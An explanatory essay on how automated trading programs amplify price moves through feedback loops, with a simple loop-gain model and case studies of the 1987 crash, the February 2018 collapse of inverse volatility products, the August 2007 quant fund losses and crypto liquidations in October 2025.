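# Automated agents that destabilize the environments they act in: lessons from algorithmic trading failures

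## How automated traders move the prices they react to

Automated trading is the buying and selling of stocks, futures, currencies and other assets by computer programs that decide when to trade and how much, within limits set by people. Some programs look for profitable trades. Many others only carry out a person's decision, such as selling a large block of shares by the end of the day. Most of them use the market price as an input, and their orders also change that price. A program that sells because the price has fallen can therefore push it down further, which gives that program and others like it a reason to sell again. Such loops have deepened several market crashes, including the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes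 during that crash.

### The order book and price impact

Most stock exchanges run on an order book, a live list of all offers to buy or sell one security. A trader adds to the list with a limit order, which sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits to be filled. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price any seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. The exchange fills a market order immediately against the best limit orders on the other side, working down the list until the order is complete. Limit orders supply liquidity (how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much), and market orders use it up.

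*Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a market order for 1,000 shares, placed when the price is $3.00, may buy 500 shares at $3.00 and the other 500 at a higher price. This change in price caused by one's own order is called price impact. The bulletin also covers the stop order, perhaps the simplest automated trader, which is an instruction to sell once the price reaches a set level. The order then becomes a market order and sells at whatever price buyers are offering, which may be well below that level.

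Many of the waiting limit orders belong to market makers, firms that offer to both buy and sell shares and earn the gap between the two prices. They do not want to keep the shares. In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) use Tokyo Stock Exchange records that tie each order to a trader, and describe market makers as switching between buying and selling in under a minute while keeping their holdings near zero. A market maker can absorb a burst of selling, but it then has to sell the shares to someone else. When a large seller keeps selling, only slower investors can stop the price from falling.

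*The endogenous dynamics of markets* (Bouchaud, 2010) puts the value of a large US company's shares on display at any moment at about 1% of a day's trading, or one hundred-thousandth of the company's market value. A fund that wants to buy 1% of the company therefore needs about 1,000 separate trades, spread over several days. Execution algorithms split the large order into small ones and decide when to send each.

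*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) measured how far orders moved the prices of all liquid stocks on the Tokyo exchange over eight years. The price change grew with the square root of order size, so an order four times as large moved the price about twice as far. By the paper's average figures, an order worth 1% of the day's trading moves the price by roughly 8% of the stock's daily volatility (the usual size of its daily swing), which is small enough for a program's designer to ignore on an ordinary day.

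Economists disagree about why orders move prices. One view is that an order may carry information, since somebody who sells in size might know something. If that were the whole explanation, a program that sells merely because the price has fallen should have little effect on the price, and the feedback loop would be weak. Bouchaud's answer is that modern markets are anonymous, so nobody can tell informed orders from uninformed ones and the price has to respond to both. Maitrier and colleagues scrambled the trader identities in the Tokyo data, combined unrelated trades into artificial "large orders", and got the same square-root curve as for the real ones. They conclude that price impact is essentially mechanical. Data from one exchange can't settle the theory, but a feedback loop needs only the weaker finding that orders move the price in much the same way whoever sends them.

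### Leverage and forced selling

Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, can force investors to sell. An investor who buys on margin pays part of the price and borrows the rest from a broker, with the securities as collateral. The broker requires the investor's equity, the value of the securities minus the loan, to stay above a set percentage of that value. In an example from the SEC's *Understanding Margin Accounts*, an investor borrows $8,000 to buy $16,000 of stock, which then falls to $12,000, leaving $4,000 of equity. A broker with a 40% requirement needs that equity to be $4,800, so it issues a margin call for the missing $800.

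An investor who meets an $800 margin call by selling stock must sell $2,000 of it, because the sale pays down the loan without adding equity. *Know What Triggers a Margin Call*, a guide from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, calculates the amount by dividing the shortfall by the margin requirement, here 40%. If the account held 1,000 shares bought at $16, the investor would have to sell 167 of them to meet the call at $12, and another 114 if the price then fell to $11. The broker may sell the shares without asking first. It may also raise the requirement when a stock becomes volatile, which forces more sales when the market is least able to absorb them.

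### A small model of the loop

Stop orders and margin accounts both add sales as the price falls. A few lines of algebra show where that leads. An outside shock lowers the price by e dollars. Automated traders sell k shares for every dollar the price falls. Value buyers, who think the stock is worth more than it now costs, buy b shares for every dollar it falls. Each share of net selling lowers the price by L dollars. If the total fall is D, net selling comes to (k − b)D shares and accounts for L(k − b)D dollars of the fall. So

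D = e + L(k − b)D, which gives D = e / (1 − L(k − b)).

The term L(k − b) is the loop gain, the further price move that a one-dollar move causes. The formula holds while the gain stays below 1.

Suppose e = $1 and L = $0.0005, with no value buyers. In this very thin market, chosen for round numbers, selling 2,000 shares lowers the price by a dollar. With k = 1,000, the first dollar of decline triggers 1,000 sales, which lower the price another 50 cents. Those 50 cents trigger 500 sales and another 25-cent drop, and the rounds keep halving until the total fall settles at $2. With k = 1,800, each round is nine-tenths the size of the one before, and the fall reaches $10. Increasing k by 80% therefore raises the decline beyond the original shock from $1 to $9. Sixteen margin accounts like the one above would give a k of about 1,800. At k = 2,000, each round is as large as the last, and the price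 keeps falling until the sellers run out of shares or something outside the model stops them.

Buyers affect the price as much as sellers do. In the table below, the shock is always $1 and the automated traders always sell 1,800 shares per dollar.

| Situation | b | L | Loop gain | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value buyers present | 1,000 | $0.0005 | 0.40 | $1.67 |
| Half of the buying withdrawn | 500 | $0.0005 | 0.65 | $2.86 |
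| All of the buying withdrawn | 0 | $0.0005 | 0.90 | $10.00 |
| Buyers stay, order book thins out | 1,000 | $0.0010 | 0.80 | $5.00 |
| Half of the buying withdrawn, book thins out | 500 | $0.0010 | 1.30 | No resting point |

Losing the first 500 shares of buying adds $1.19 to the fall, and losing the next 500 adds another $7.14. A market can therefore lose many of its buyers with little visible effect, then fall sharply when the rest leave.

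The lower rows, where L goes up, are probably closer to a real crash. According to Bouchaud, selling in calm conditions draws in new buy orders that cushion it. But when prices start to jump around, liquidity providers cancel their orders and the spread widens, which makes prices jump more and leads to more cancellations. In simulations of 1,000 random financial systems under a severe shock, *Price-mediated contagion with endogenous market liquidity* (2023) found an average final price of 0.907 with fixed liquidity and 0.814 when the market makers could get into distress themselves, with some falls of more than 30%.

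The constant L is the model's weakest part. Under a strict square-root law, the loop would always settle, because each further share sold would move the price less than the one before. But the law can't be relied on to stay fixed in a crash, because it describes averages and the price impact it predicts scales with the day's volatility, which a crash raises.

The model also doesn't specify how long a round of selling takes. If a round takes a day, value buyers have time to notice a bargain and raise the money. If it takes a few milliseconds, they don't, so b stays close to zero throughout the episode, however many willing buyers exist. The main change automation makes is to shorten the rounds. Hammond and colleagues make a related point about oversight, that competition pushes firms towards programs that act much faster than the people supervising them.

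Estimates of the gain in real markets are scarce. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, derive a multiplier of the same form for investors whose AI systems share signals. They estimate their version of the gain at 0.15 to 0.35, enough to increase extreme losses by 18 to 54%. They acknowledge that any model of feedback amplification produces this form, so the formula cannot identify the mechanism. Their data come from quarterly filings, which cannot capture a feedback loop that lasts only minutes.

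### Endogenous risk

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) defines endogenous risk as the risk from shocks that a system generates and amplifies within itself, rather than shocks from outside. It appears when individuals both react to their environment and affect it through their actions.

London's Millennium Bridge illustrates how traders can move the prices they react to. The footbridge opened on 10 June 2000 and swayed so violently under the crowd that its operators closed it for more than 18 months. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and the engineers had reason to expect these pushes to cancel out, because a thousand strangers are very unlikely to fall into step by chance. That reasoning holds only if walkers ignore the bridge. When it moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which made it move more. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly as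 the number of walkers rose to 156, then increased sharply when ten more stepped on. The small model behaves similarly, showing little effect until the gain gets close to 1.

Danielsson and Shin argue that standard risk management treats the market as a roulette wheel, whose outcomes do not depend on the bets, when in a crisis it is closer to poker, where outcomes depend on what the other players do. A firm that simulates a shock to its own portfolio while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed measures e but leaves out the multiplier. They add that the roulette view does little harm when traders hold varied opinions and positions, because their reactions then largely offset one another.

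It is harder to say how much ordinary price movement comes from inside the market. Bouchaud counted one-minute price jumps more than four times the recent average and found seven or eight per stock per day, against about one news item per stock every three days. Most jumps remained unexplained after he added market-wide and sector news. Some may reflect private information, though Bouchaud objects that an investor with such information would trade slowly to avoid revealing it. The count is good evidence that prices often jump without public news, but weaker evidence that a selling loop caused any particular jump.

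### Three ways to fail

A single large program can trade without accounting for its own effect on the price. If one program does all the selling in the example without buyers, 1,800 shares for each dollar of decline, it sells 18,000 shares to protect against a $1 decline and ends up with a $10 decline. Its own orders defeat its purpose, whether that was to limit a loss or to get a client a decent price. The program's owner can fix this alone by making it factor in how its orders move the price.

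Many small programs can produce the same fall by acting alike. Suppose the 1,800 shares are split among eighteen traders, who each sell 100 for each dollar the price falls. Tested alone, any one of them turns a $1 shock into a fall of $1.05 and looks harmless. Together they produce the $10 fall, and each one's attempt to cut its losses adds to the losses of all eighteen. One careful owner cannot fix this, because the price still falls by $6.67 if a single trader stops selling. The traders don't have to copy or even know of each other; similar rules and the same price feed are enough. Hammond and colleagues worry that a handful of AI models could end up making the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), shows mathematically that a fault in a shared model remains a common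 shock however many agents run on it, though the paper's numbers are only illustrative.

A malfunctioning program can disrupt a market without reacting to prices. A programming or input error makes it send orders that nobody intended, and at 1,000 orders a second it sends 60,000 in the minute a person spends working out what is wrong. The program is no longer pursuing the objective its owner gave it. The firm acquires positions it never wanted, and its own orders worsen the price of each further trade. For everyone else in the market, the malfunction is the outside shock e, which their programs may amplify.

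Exchanges, regulators and trading firms have responded with four kinds of controls. Trading halts stop a security or a whole market after a large price move, which gives buyers time to come back. Pre-trade limits block an order before it reaches the market if it breaks a size, price or capital limit. Kill switches stop a system from sending orders and cancel those still open. With impact-aware execution, a program estimates how far its own orders will move the price, and slows down or trades less when the cost is too high.

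## Funds forced to trade with the market: October 1987 and 5 February 2018

A put option gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, however far the market price has fallen. A pension fund that owns shares can therefore limit its losses by buying puts on them. In the 1980s several firms offered such funds a cheaper substitute called portfolio insurance, in which a computer model calculated the trades needed to copy the put.

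The copying works because shares combined with a put behave like a mixture of shares and cash. When the price is far above the fixed price, the put is nearly worthless and the combination moves with the shares. When the price is far below it, gains on the put cancel losses on the shares, as if the fund held cash. A fund can get much the same result without the put by holding the right mixture and moving from shares into cash as the price falls. For example, suppose a fund wants to protect shares that cost $100 with a one-year put at $90. With volatility of 20% a year and no interest, it would use the standard option formula to calculate that it should hold 0.73 of a share for each share protected. That falls to 0.54 at a price of $90 and 0.31 at $80, so the fund sells 0.19 of a share over the first $10 of decline and 0.23 over the next $10.

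Selling after falls and buying back after rises loses a little money each time. In Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former investigator of the crash explains that these losses were supposed to be less than the price of a real put option, as they are when the market moves less than option sellers expect. The option formula also has no term for the effect of the fund's own sales on the share price.

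### October 1987

The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion in assets, after growing more than fourfold in 1987 alone. A typical model required selling over 20% of a portfolio after the market fell 10%, which meant at least $12 billion of sales across the industry. Some pension funds had also bought more shares than they otherwise would have, because they trusted the insurance to get them out in time.

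From 14 to 16 October, a poor trade figure and a bill against tax breaks for takeovers helped push US shares down by about 10%. By Friday's close the insurers had sold less than $4 billion of the $12 billion. One adviser told its client over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders understood the rules and could see the backlog, so some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

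On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% and futures on the S&P 500 share index fell 29%. Portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures, over 40% of the day's volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares, roughly a tenth of all sales on the New York Stock Exchange. One investor sold more than half of that in 13 waves of almost $100 million each. Financial History (2018) traces these sales to General Motors' portfolio and its manager, Wells Fargo.

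Index arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures to shares by buying futures when they were cheap relative to shares and selling the shares. This trade normally keeps the two prices together, but after about 2 p.m. delays in the exchange's order system made it too risky for many of them, and futures dropped far below the value of the shares. The gap scared off potential buyers of shares, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes. Even then, the insurers had carried out only a fraction of the $20 billion to $30 billion of sales their formulas required over those days. The task force concluded that an "illusion of liquidity" had led them to adopt a strategy the market could not accommodate.

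How much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash is still disputed. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), examined the theory that insurance and arbitrage had fed each other in a cascade and found it unconvincing. In its view, such trading at most briefly realigned futures and share prices in response to a wider change in what investors thought shares were worth. Some of the task force's own figures fit that view. London was already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. The insurers' sales made up about 14% of the $41 billion traded in shares and futures that day, and among large institutions, mutual funds sold more shares than the insurers did.

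The best evidence for the cascade is from Tuesday. At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago exchange suspended trading in the futures, which shut most of the insurers out of the market, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed soon after 1 p.m., the insurers started selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The insurers' selling may not explain all of these moves, since companies were announcing plans to buy back their own shares that day, and the suspension also removed a cheaper alternative to buying shares.

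The Dow fell from about 2,250 on the Friday before the crash to 1,738 at Monday's close, then later settled between 1,900 and 2,000, recovering between a third and a half of Monday's loss. Investors seem to have lowered their estimate of what shares were worth, and forced selling seems to have pushed prices well below that estimate. This division of the loss is only rough, because a crash can itself reduce what investors are willing to pay. Exchanges responded with market-wide trading halts, which the task force had recommended, but the same kind of forced trade came back in another product.

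### The daily trade of a leveraged fund

A leveraged fund promises its investors a fixed multiple of an index's daily return. With a multiple of 2, it gains 2% when the index rises 1%. An inverse fund sells futures short to get a multiple of -1, so it gains 1% when the index falls 1%. Both kinds of fund must trade each day to keep their promise. *The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds* (Cheng and Madhavan, 2009) provided a common framework for them.

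The fund has assets A and a multiple m, so it starts the day with futures worth mA, which is negative for a short position. The index then returns r.

- The fund's assets are now A(1 + mr).
- Its futures position is now worth mA(1 + r).
- To deliver m times the next day's return, it needs a position of mA(1 + mr).

The fund has to trade the difference between the last two:

mA(1 + mr) − mA(1 + r) = m(m − 1)Ar

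This equals 2Ar for both m = 2 and m = -1, since (-1)(-2) = 2. Here is what happens to two funds with $1 billion each when futures rise 10%.

| | m = 2 | m = -1 |
|---|---|---|
| Futures position at the start | $2.0bn | -$1.0bn |
| Assets after the rise | $1.2bn | $0.9bn |
| Futures position after the rise | $2.2bn | -$1.1bn |
| Position needed for the next day | $2.4bn | -$0.9bn |
| Trade | Buy $0.2bn | Buy $0.2bn |

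The first fund has made money and needs a bigger position to match its larger assets. The second has lost money, and its short position is now too large for its assets, so it buys back some futures. Although their investors made opposite bets, the two funds together buy $400 million after a rise and sell the same amount after an equal fall. An ordinary fund with m = 1 doesn't have to trade.

Economists had noticed the resemblance to 1987 well before February 2018. Tuzun (2013), in *Are Leveraged and Inverse ETFs the New Portfolio Insurers?*, calculated that a 1% rise in broad US share indexes led these funds to buy the equivalent of $1.04 billion of stock, and argued that they had added to market volatility in the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

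### 5 February 2018

The funds that failed in 2018 tracked volatility. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next 30 days, calculated from option prices. Investors can't buy the index itself, but they can trade futures on it, and several products offered positive or negative multiples of the return on those futures. The largest inverse product was XIV, a note issued by Credit Suisse. A note is a promise to pay according to a formula, and the bank hedged that promise with short futures, so it had to make the same daily trade as a fund.

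Inverse volatility products, a bet on calm markets, had been very profitable. Maizels calculates in *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, a Bank of England staff article, that holding one from 2013 to 2017 would have multiplied an investor's money about eightfold. According to *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the main leveraged and inverse volatility products held about $4 billion by the end of 2017. Though small relative to the stock market, this was a large sum relative to the market for VIX futures.

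The S&P 500 lost about 4% on Monday 5 February. VIX futures rose through the day, so anyone who knew the formula could tell that both kinds of product would have to buy before 16:15, when they calculated their closing values. The BIS found that other traders seem to have started bidding up the futures in anticipation around 15:30. Every further rise increased the amount the products had to buy.

By the time the stock market closed at 16:00, XIV's calculated value had fallen from $108.37 to $72.59, according to *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which took its facts from a complaint by XIV investors. About a quarter of the entire VIX futures market, 115,862 contracts, changed hands in a single minute at 16:08. XIV was worth about $20 at 16:09 and just over $4 at 16:15.

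The BIS puts XIV's loss at 84%, but the court's figures imply 96%. An 84% loss would have left the note worth about $17, a value it fell through between 16:09 and 16:15. Either loss allowed Credit Suisse to redeem the notes early, which the terms permitted after a one-day fall of 80%. The bank announced the early redemption the next day and later paid holders $5.99 a note.

Many investors could not see this as it happened. For an hour after 16:09, the published value of XIV stayed between about $24 and $27, and investors bought over $700 million of the notes, according to the complaint. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which calculated the underlying index, had an undisclosed quality-control feature meant to catch bad data. The feature led it to publish stale values, which hid a real price move. The company later settled charges over this with the SEC (2021).

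The investors also allege that Credit Suisse engineered the collapse by buying more than 105,000 contracts in 15 minutes. They were still pursuing the case in March 2026, when they filed Set Capital LLC's *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Intent matters much more for the bank's liability than for the mechanism, since the formula required heavy buying in any case. Maizels reports that Bank of England contacts estimated that issuers needed 120,000 to 250,000 contracts that day, or 55% to 110% of an average day's trading in the two nearest contracts.

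The effect on shares is less certain. Dealers who sold VIX futures to the products stood to lose if volatility kept rising, so they hedged by selling S&P 500 futures, which pushed share prices down. In the BIS data, peaks and troughs in VIX futures came slightly before those in S&P 500 futures. Maizels is sceptical, citing market contacts who generally see no such spillover and noting that shares in the S&P 500 were worth $24 trillion. The stock market had also closed eight minutes before the burst of buying at 16:08, so only the earlier bidding could have contributed to the day's fall in shares. A spillover into share futures after the close is more plausible, though the order of the price moves doesn't prove that one caused the other.

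### Cutting the leverage

Two large funds from the same company survived. On 26 February their manager, ProShare Capital Management (2018), announced that from the next day's close its inverse fund would aim for -0.5 times the daily return on VIX futures, and its leveraged fund for 1.5 times. The previous multiples were -1 and 2, according to the exchange's filing in the Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2018).

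With the new multiples, the formula gives (-0.5)(-1.5)Ar and (1.5)(0.5)Ar. Both equal 0.75Ar, so the forced trade fell by five-eighths from 2Ar. The inverse fund had $797 million at the time, according to *U.S. volatility fund sponsor to tamp down risky strategy* (Hunnicutt, 2018). If futures rose 10%, the fund would have had to buy about $159 million of them under the old multiple and about $60 million under the new one. Under the new multiple, VIX futures would also have to triple in a day, rather than double, to wipe out the fund.

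Investors can undo part of the change. Someone who wants the old exposure can put twice as much into the half-strength inverse fund, and those two dollars force a trade of 1.5r, where one dollar in the old fund forced 2r. If everyone did this, forced trading would fall by only a quarter. Maizels found that the volatility exposure of leveraged products fell by about three-quarters after early February, but that fall reflects both the lower multiples and investors' huge losses. It is therefore weak evidence of how much the lower multiples would reduce forced trading if the money came back.

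The change also hurt traders who had bought options on the two funds expecting the funds' prices to keep swinging as widely as before. Kawa (2018), in *Volatility Options Suffer Bloodbath as ProShares Tweaks Funds*, quotes a strategist's estimate that more than $100 million of option value disappeared at once.

### Why the rule fails at scale

Daily rebalancing lets a fund with $10 million keep its promise to investors, and its purchases are too small to affect the price. But the forced trade grows in proportion to the fund's assets, while the market it trades in may not grow. For these funds, the loop gain in the first section's model is the sum of m(m − 1)A over all the funds, multiplied by the effect of each dollar of buying on the price.

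Suppose every $1 billion of buying raises VIX futures by 10%, and news alone would raise them by 20%. The table shows the total rise when two funds of equal size use the old multiples of 2 and -1, and when they use 1.5 and -0.5.

| Assets of each fund | Gain, old multiples | Total rise | Gain, new multiples | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.004 | 20.1% | 0.0015 | 20.0% |
| $1 billion | 0.40 | 33.3% | 0.15 | 23.5% |
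| $2 billion | 0.80 | 100% | 0.30 | 28.6% |
| $2.5 billion | 1.00 | No resting point | 0.375 | 32.0% |

At $2 billion, the old inverse fund loses everything on news that would have cost it a fifth of its value if nobody had rebalanced. The price effect is invented, but the real gain may have been close to the gain in that row. The XIV investors' complaint puts the usual rise in VIX futures after a 4% fall in shares at 15% to 25%, and Maizels reports an actual rise of 96%. If the loop accounts for the whole difference, the gain was roughly 0.75 to 0.85. This is an upper estimate that relies on a figure from one side in a lawsuit, and some of the extra rise may have been ordinary fear. But Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen also blame the combination of rebalancing and the funds' large share of the futures market, according to *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products*, the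 CFA Institute's summary of their study. They recommend publishing issuers' market shares so that others can see concentration building.

The trade was worse because others could foresee it, even though sellers should in principle welcome a purchase they know is mechanical, since it contains no news about what futures are worth. These buyers had a deadline, no price limit, and an order that grew as the price rose. Other traders could profit by buying before them, and a dealer who sold to them early risked a large loss. Barton (2018), in *How XIV imploded*, writes that dealers in this position raise their prices or stop offering to sell.

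The formula may overstate the danger. Melin's *Preliminary Fed Report Says Don't Fear Leveraged ETFs* cites Federal Reserve researchers Ivanov and Lenkey, who found that money moving in and out of such funds greatly reduces the rebalancing they need. If investors take profits from the leveraged fund after a rise, it needs less exposure and buys less. If they put new money into the losing inverse fund, it needs a larger short position and has less to buy back. On an ordinary day this could offset much of the trade. But on 5 February the decisive buying took minutes, and Maizels describes the offsetting flows as arriving in the days after a spike.

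The danger was already known. Barton, a volatility trader, had warned in August 2017 that the trade was becoming crowded. According to the complaint, Credit Suisse's hedging had driven up VIX futures in 2011, 2015 and 2016, yet the bank offered another 16 million notes one week before the collapse. Barton estimated that a $2 billion product earned nearly $30 million a year in fees, which made closing it unattractive. Capping its size was risky for investors. When Credit Suisse stopped issuing new units of a leveraged volatility note in 2012, buyers bid the existing ones up to 90% above their underlying value, then lost heavily when the bank resumed issuing.

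## Crowded positions and forced selling: quant funds in August 2007 and crypto exchanges in October 2025

XIV's formula was public, so other traders could predict its purchases. The hedge funds that lost heavily in August 2007 kept their models secret, and no formula forced them to trade on a given day. They still seem to have sold the same shares in the same week, because they held similar portfolios and each needed to limit its losses.

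These were quantitative funds, or quants, which choose shares with statistical models. Many were market-neutral, meaning that for every dollar of shares they owned, they sold short a dollar of other shares. To sell short, they borrowed shares and sold them, planning to buy them back later at a lower price. When the whole market falls, the gain on the short side roughly cancels the loss on the shares owned. Such a fund makes money if the shares it owns do better than those it sold short.

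### How separate models chose the same shares

*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007), the best-known study of the episode, argues that quant funds made similar bets because they searched the same historical data and found the same few patterns. For example, shares that were cheap relative to earnings had tended to do well, as had shares that had been rising for six months. Many managers also used the same commercial risk models. Managers who built their models independently could therefore still end up with much the same shares, and AI models trained on the same data might also come to behave alike.

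Positions are crowded when many investors hold similar ones. If one investor has to sell, the others lose money, and the funds most likely to buy may already own the shares. By early 2007, the two main categories of fund that both owned and shorted shares had over $160 billion.

Crowding also encouraged borrowing. A simple quant strategy that earned 1.38% a day before costs in 1995 earned 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo calculate that a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007 to match what the strategy earned at 2:1 in 1998. The funds didn't publish their leverage, so the increase in borrowing is an inference from falling returns.

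### Three days of losses and a rebound

The funds didn't publish their trades either, so Khandani and Lo simulated that simple strategy, which they call contrarian. Every day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, taking larger positions in shares whose returns were further from the average. It profits when prices bounce back and loses when they keep moving in the same direction, as they may when a large seller takes several days to finish, so its losses can help detect big liquidations.

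The table shows its returns in the second week of August at the standard 2:1 leverage and at 8:1, roughly the paper's estimate for 2006. The last column shows the value of $100 invested at Monday's close with 8:1 leverage.

| Day | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 | Value of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | -1.16% | -4.64% | $95 |
| Wednesday 8 August | -2.83% | -11.33% | $85 |
| Thursday 9 August | -2.86% | -11.43% | $75 |
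| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | $93 |

A fund that halved its leverage on Thursday night would have ended the week with about $84. Cutting risk after the losses was therefore expensive, but many funds had little choice because their lenders limited how much they could lose. Real funds had losses of similar size. In a follow-up study, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) cite press reports that one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

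The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, then lost 2.95% on Thursday. The market-wide trading halts introduced after 1987 take effect when the overall market falls sharply, so they could not have helped funds that were losing money while the market rose. Halts in single stocks would probably not have helped much either, because the losses came from modest moves in many stocks.

### The unwind hypothesis

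Khandani and Lo propose that one or more large market-neutral portfolios were liquidated quickly, perhaps to raise cash for losses on US mortgages. Selling the shares these portfolios owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares they had shorted pushed those prices up, so any fund with similar positions lost on both sides. Some of these funds then cut their own positions, which caused Thursday's further losses. Prices recovered once the selling stopped.

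The rebound is strong evidence for this account. If investors had learned something bad about the shares, prices should have stayed low. The simulated losses were worst in mid-sized companies, whose shares were liquid enough for large funds to trade and still offered some profit. In August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing, the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. That fits the idea that crowding and leverage grew between 1998 and 2007.

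In their 2008 study, Khandani and Lo ranked shares by five measures that quants commonly used and checked whether the highest- and lowest-ranked shares traded unusually often. The rankings explained less than 5% of the differences in turnover between shares throughout the first half of 2007, but over 10% in early August. A simulated market-making strategy lost money that week, which Khandani and Lo take as a sign that real market makers began withdrawing capital on 8 August. In the first section's model, this corresponds to b falling while sales rise.

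All this evidence is indirect. It includes no records of which fund sold what, and the contrarian strategy loses money whenever prices trend, whatever the reason. *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) looked for the episode in hedge funds' quarterly holdings. Forced liquidations should appear as unusually similar sales, but in that quarter the purchases stood out as unusually similar. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because quarterly data can't show shares that a fund sold in August and bought back by the end of September. A crowded liquidation still explains the combination of a calm market, heavy losses and a sharp rebound better than bad news about the shares would, though who sold first, and why, is still a guess.

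In 2007, Khandani and Lo assumed that people inside the industry knew what had happened to quant funds that August. A year later, they thought that even those directly involved may not have understood the wider situation. Each manager could see their own fund's losses, but not how many other funds held the same positions.

### How a crypto exchange closes a losing position

In October 2025 nobody had to decide to sell. Most leveraged crypto trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. According to Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, some exchanges offer leverage of up to 125 times, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share index futures in Chicago. Software called a liquidation engine keeps losing traders from owing more than they deposited:

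1. The exchange continuously adds each trader's profit or loss to the collateral the trader has posted. It values the position at a reference price called the mark price.
2. When the remaining equity falls below a set minimum, the maintenance margin, the engine closes some or all of the position by trading on the order book.
3. If the trade gets a worse price than the bankruptcy price, at which the collateral is exactly used up, the exchange has a shortfall. An insurance fund covers it first.
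4. If the fund runs out, the exchange forcibly closes the positions of traders who are winning on the other side. This is auto-deleveraging.

The exchange Hyperliquid also has a vault that acts as a buyer of last resort. OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* explains that the vault takes over a position once its equity falls below two-thirds of the maintenance margin.

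One liquidation can lead to another. For example, three traders have each bought 100,000 coins at $100, a position of $10 million, with different amounts of collateral. The exchange sells a trader's coins when the trader has $100,000 of collateral left.

| Leverage | Collateral | Forced sale at | Bankruptcy price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | $0.5 million | $96 | $95 |
| 10 times | $1 million | $91 | $90 |
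| 5 times | $2 million | $81 | $80 |

Suppose selling 100,000 coins lowers the price by $5. Bad news takes the price from $100 to $96, and the engine sells the 20-times trader's coins. That lowers the price to $91, so the engine sells the 10-times trader's coins too, and the price ends at $86. The 5-times trader survives because that position can withstand a fall of almost $19. But if the order book thins out after the first sale, so that each later sale lowers the price by $10, the second sale takes it to $81 and the engine sells the 5-times trader's coins as well. The price ends at $71, although the news itself lowered it by only $4.

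The exchange also loses money on the engine's sales. The first 100,000 coins sell for an average of about $93.50 as the price slides from $96 to $91. That average is $1.50 below the bankruptcy price, which leaves a shortfall of $150,000.

### What auto-deleveraging does to the winners

Suppose the price drops straight from $91 to $86 before the engine can sell the 10-times trader's coins, and the insurance fund is empty. Another trader shorted 100,000 coins at $100 and has a paper profit of $1.4 million. The exchange matches the two positions and closes both at $90, the 10-times trader's bankruptcy price. The short seller gets $1 million instead of $1.4 million, and the $400,000 difference covers the shortfall.

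Auto-deleveraging can stop the chain of forced sales because it puts no coins on the order book. But it can also create new sellers. If a trader held the winning short position as a hedge for coins owned elsewhere, closing it leaves those coins unprotected in a falling market, and the trader may sell them.

The exchange BitMEX chooses which winning positions to close by multiplying each position's percentage profit by its leverage and starting with the highest score. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* describes a ranking that also uses profit and leverage. Chitra estimates that well over 95% of perpetual futures trading takes place on exchanges that use BitMEX's type of ranking.

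### 10 October 2025

The trigger was an unexpected US announcement of 100% tariffs on Chinese imports. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) reports that exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts within a few hours, roughly ten times as much as in any earlier episode. That total is the size of the positions, as *Crypto Liquidations Close Leveraged Positions When Margin Falls Short* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out, and how much traders lost is unknown. In the example above, liquidating the 20-times trader, who put up only $500,000, adds almost $10 million to such a total.

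The most detailed evidence comes from Hyperliquid, which publishes every forced trade. In *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026) count $2.1 billion of liquidations on the exchange between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC. Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging in about 16 rounds, although exchanges had designed it as a last resort to be used once. The researchers estimate that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more profit from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. When they replayed the same data, their best alternative rule took only about $3 million too much. The replay can't show how traders would have behaved under a different rule, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the way Hyperliquid ranked traders for auto-deleveraging was poor.

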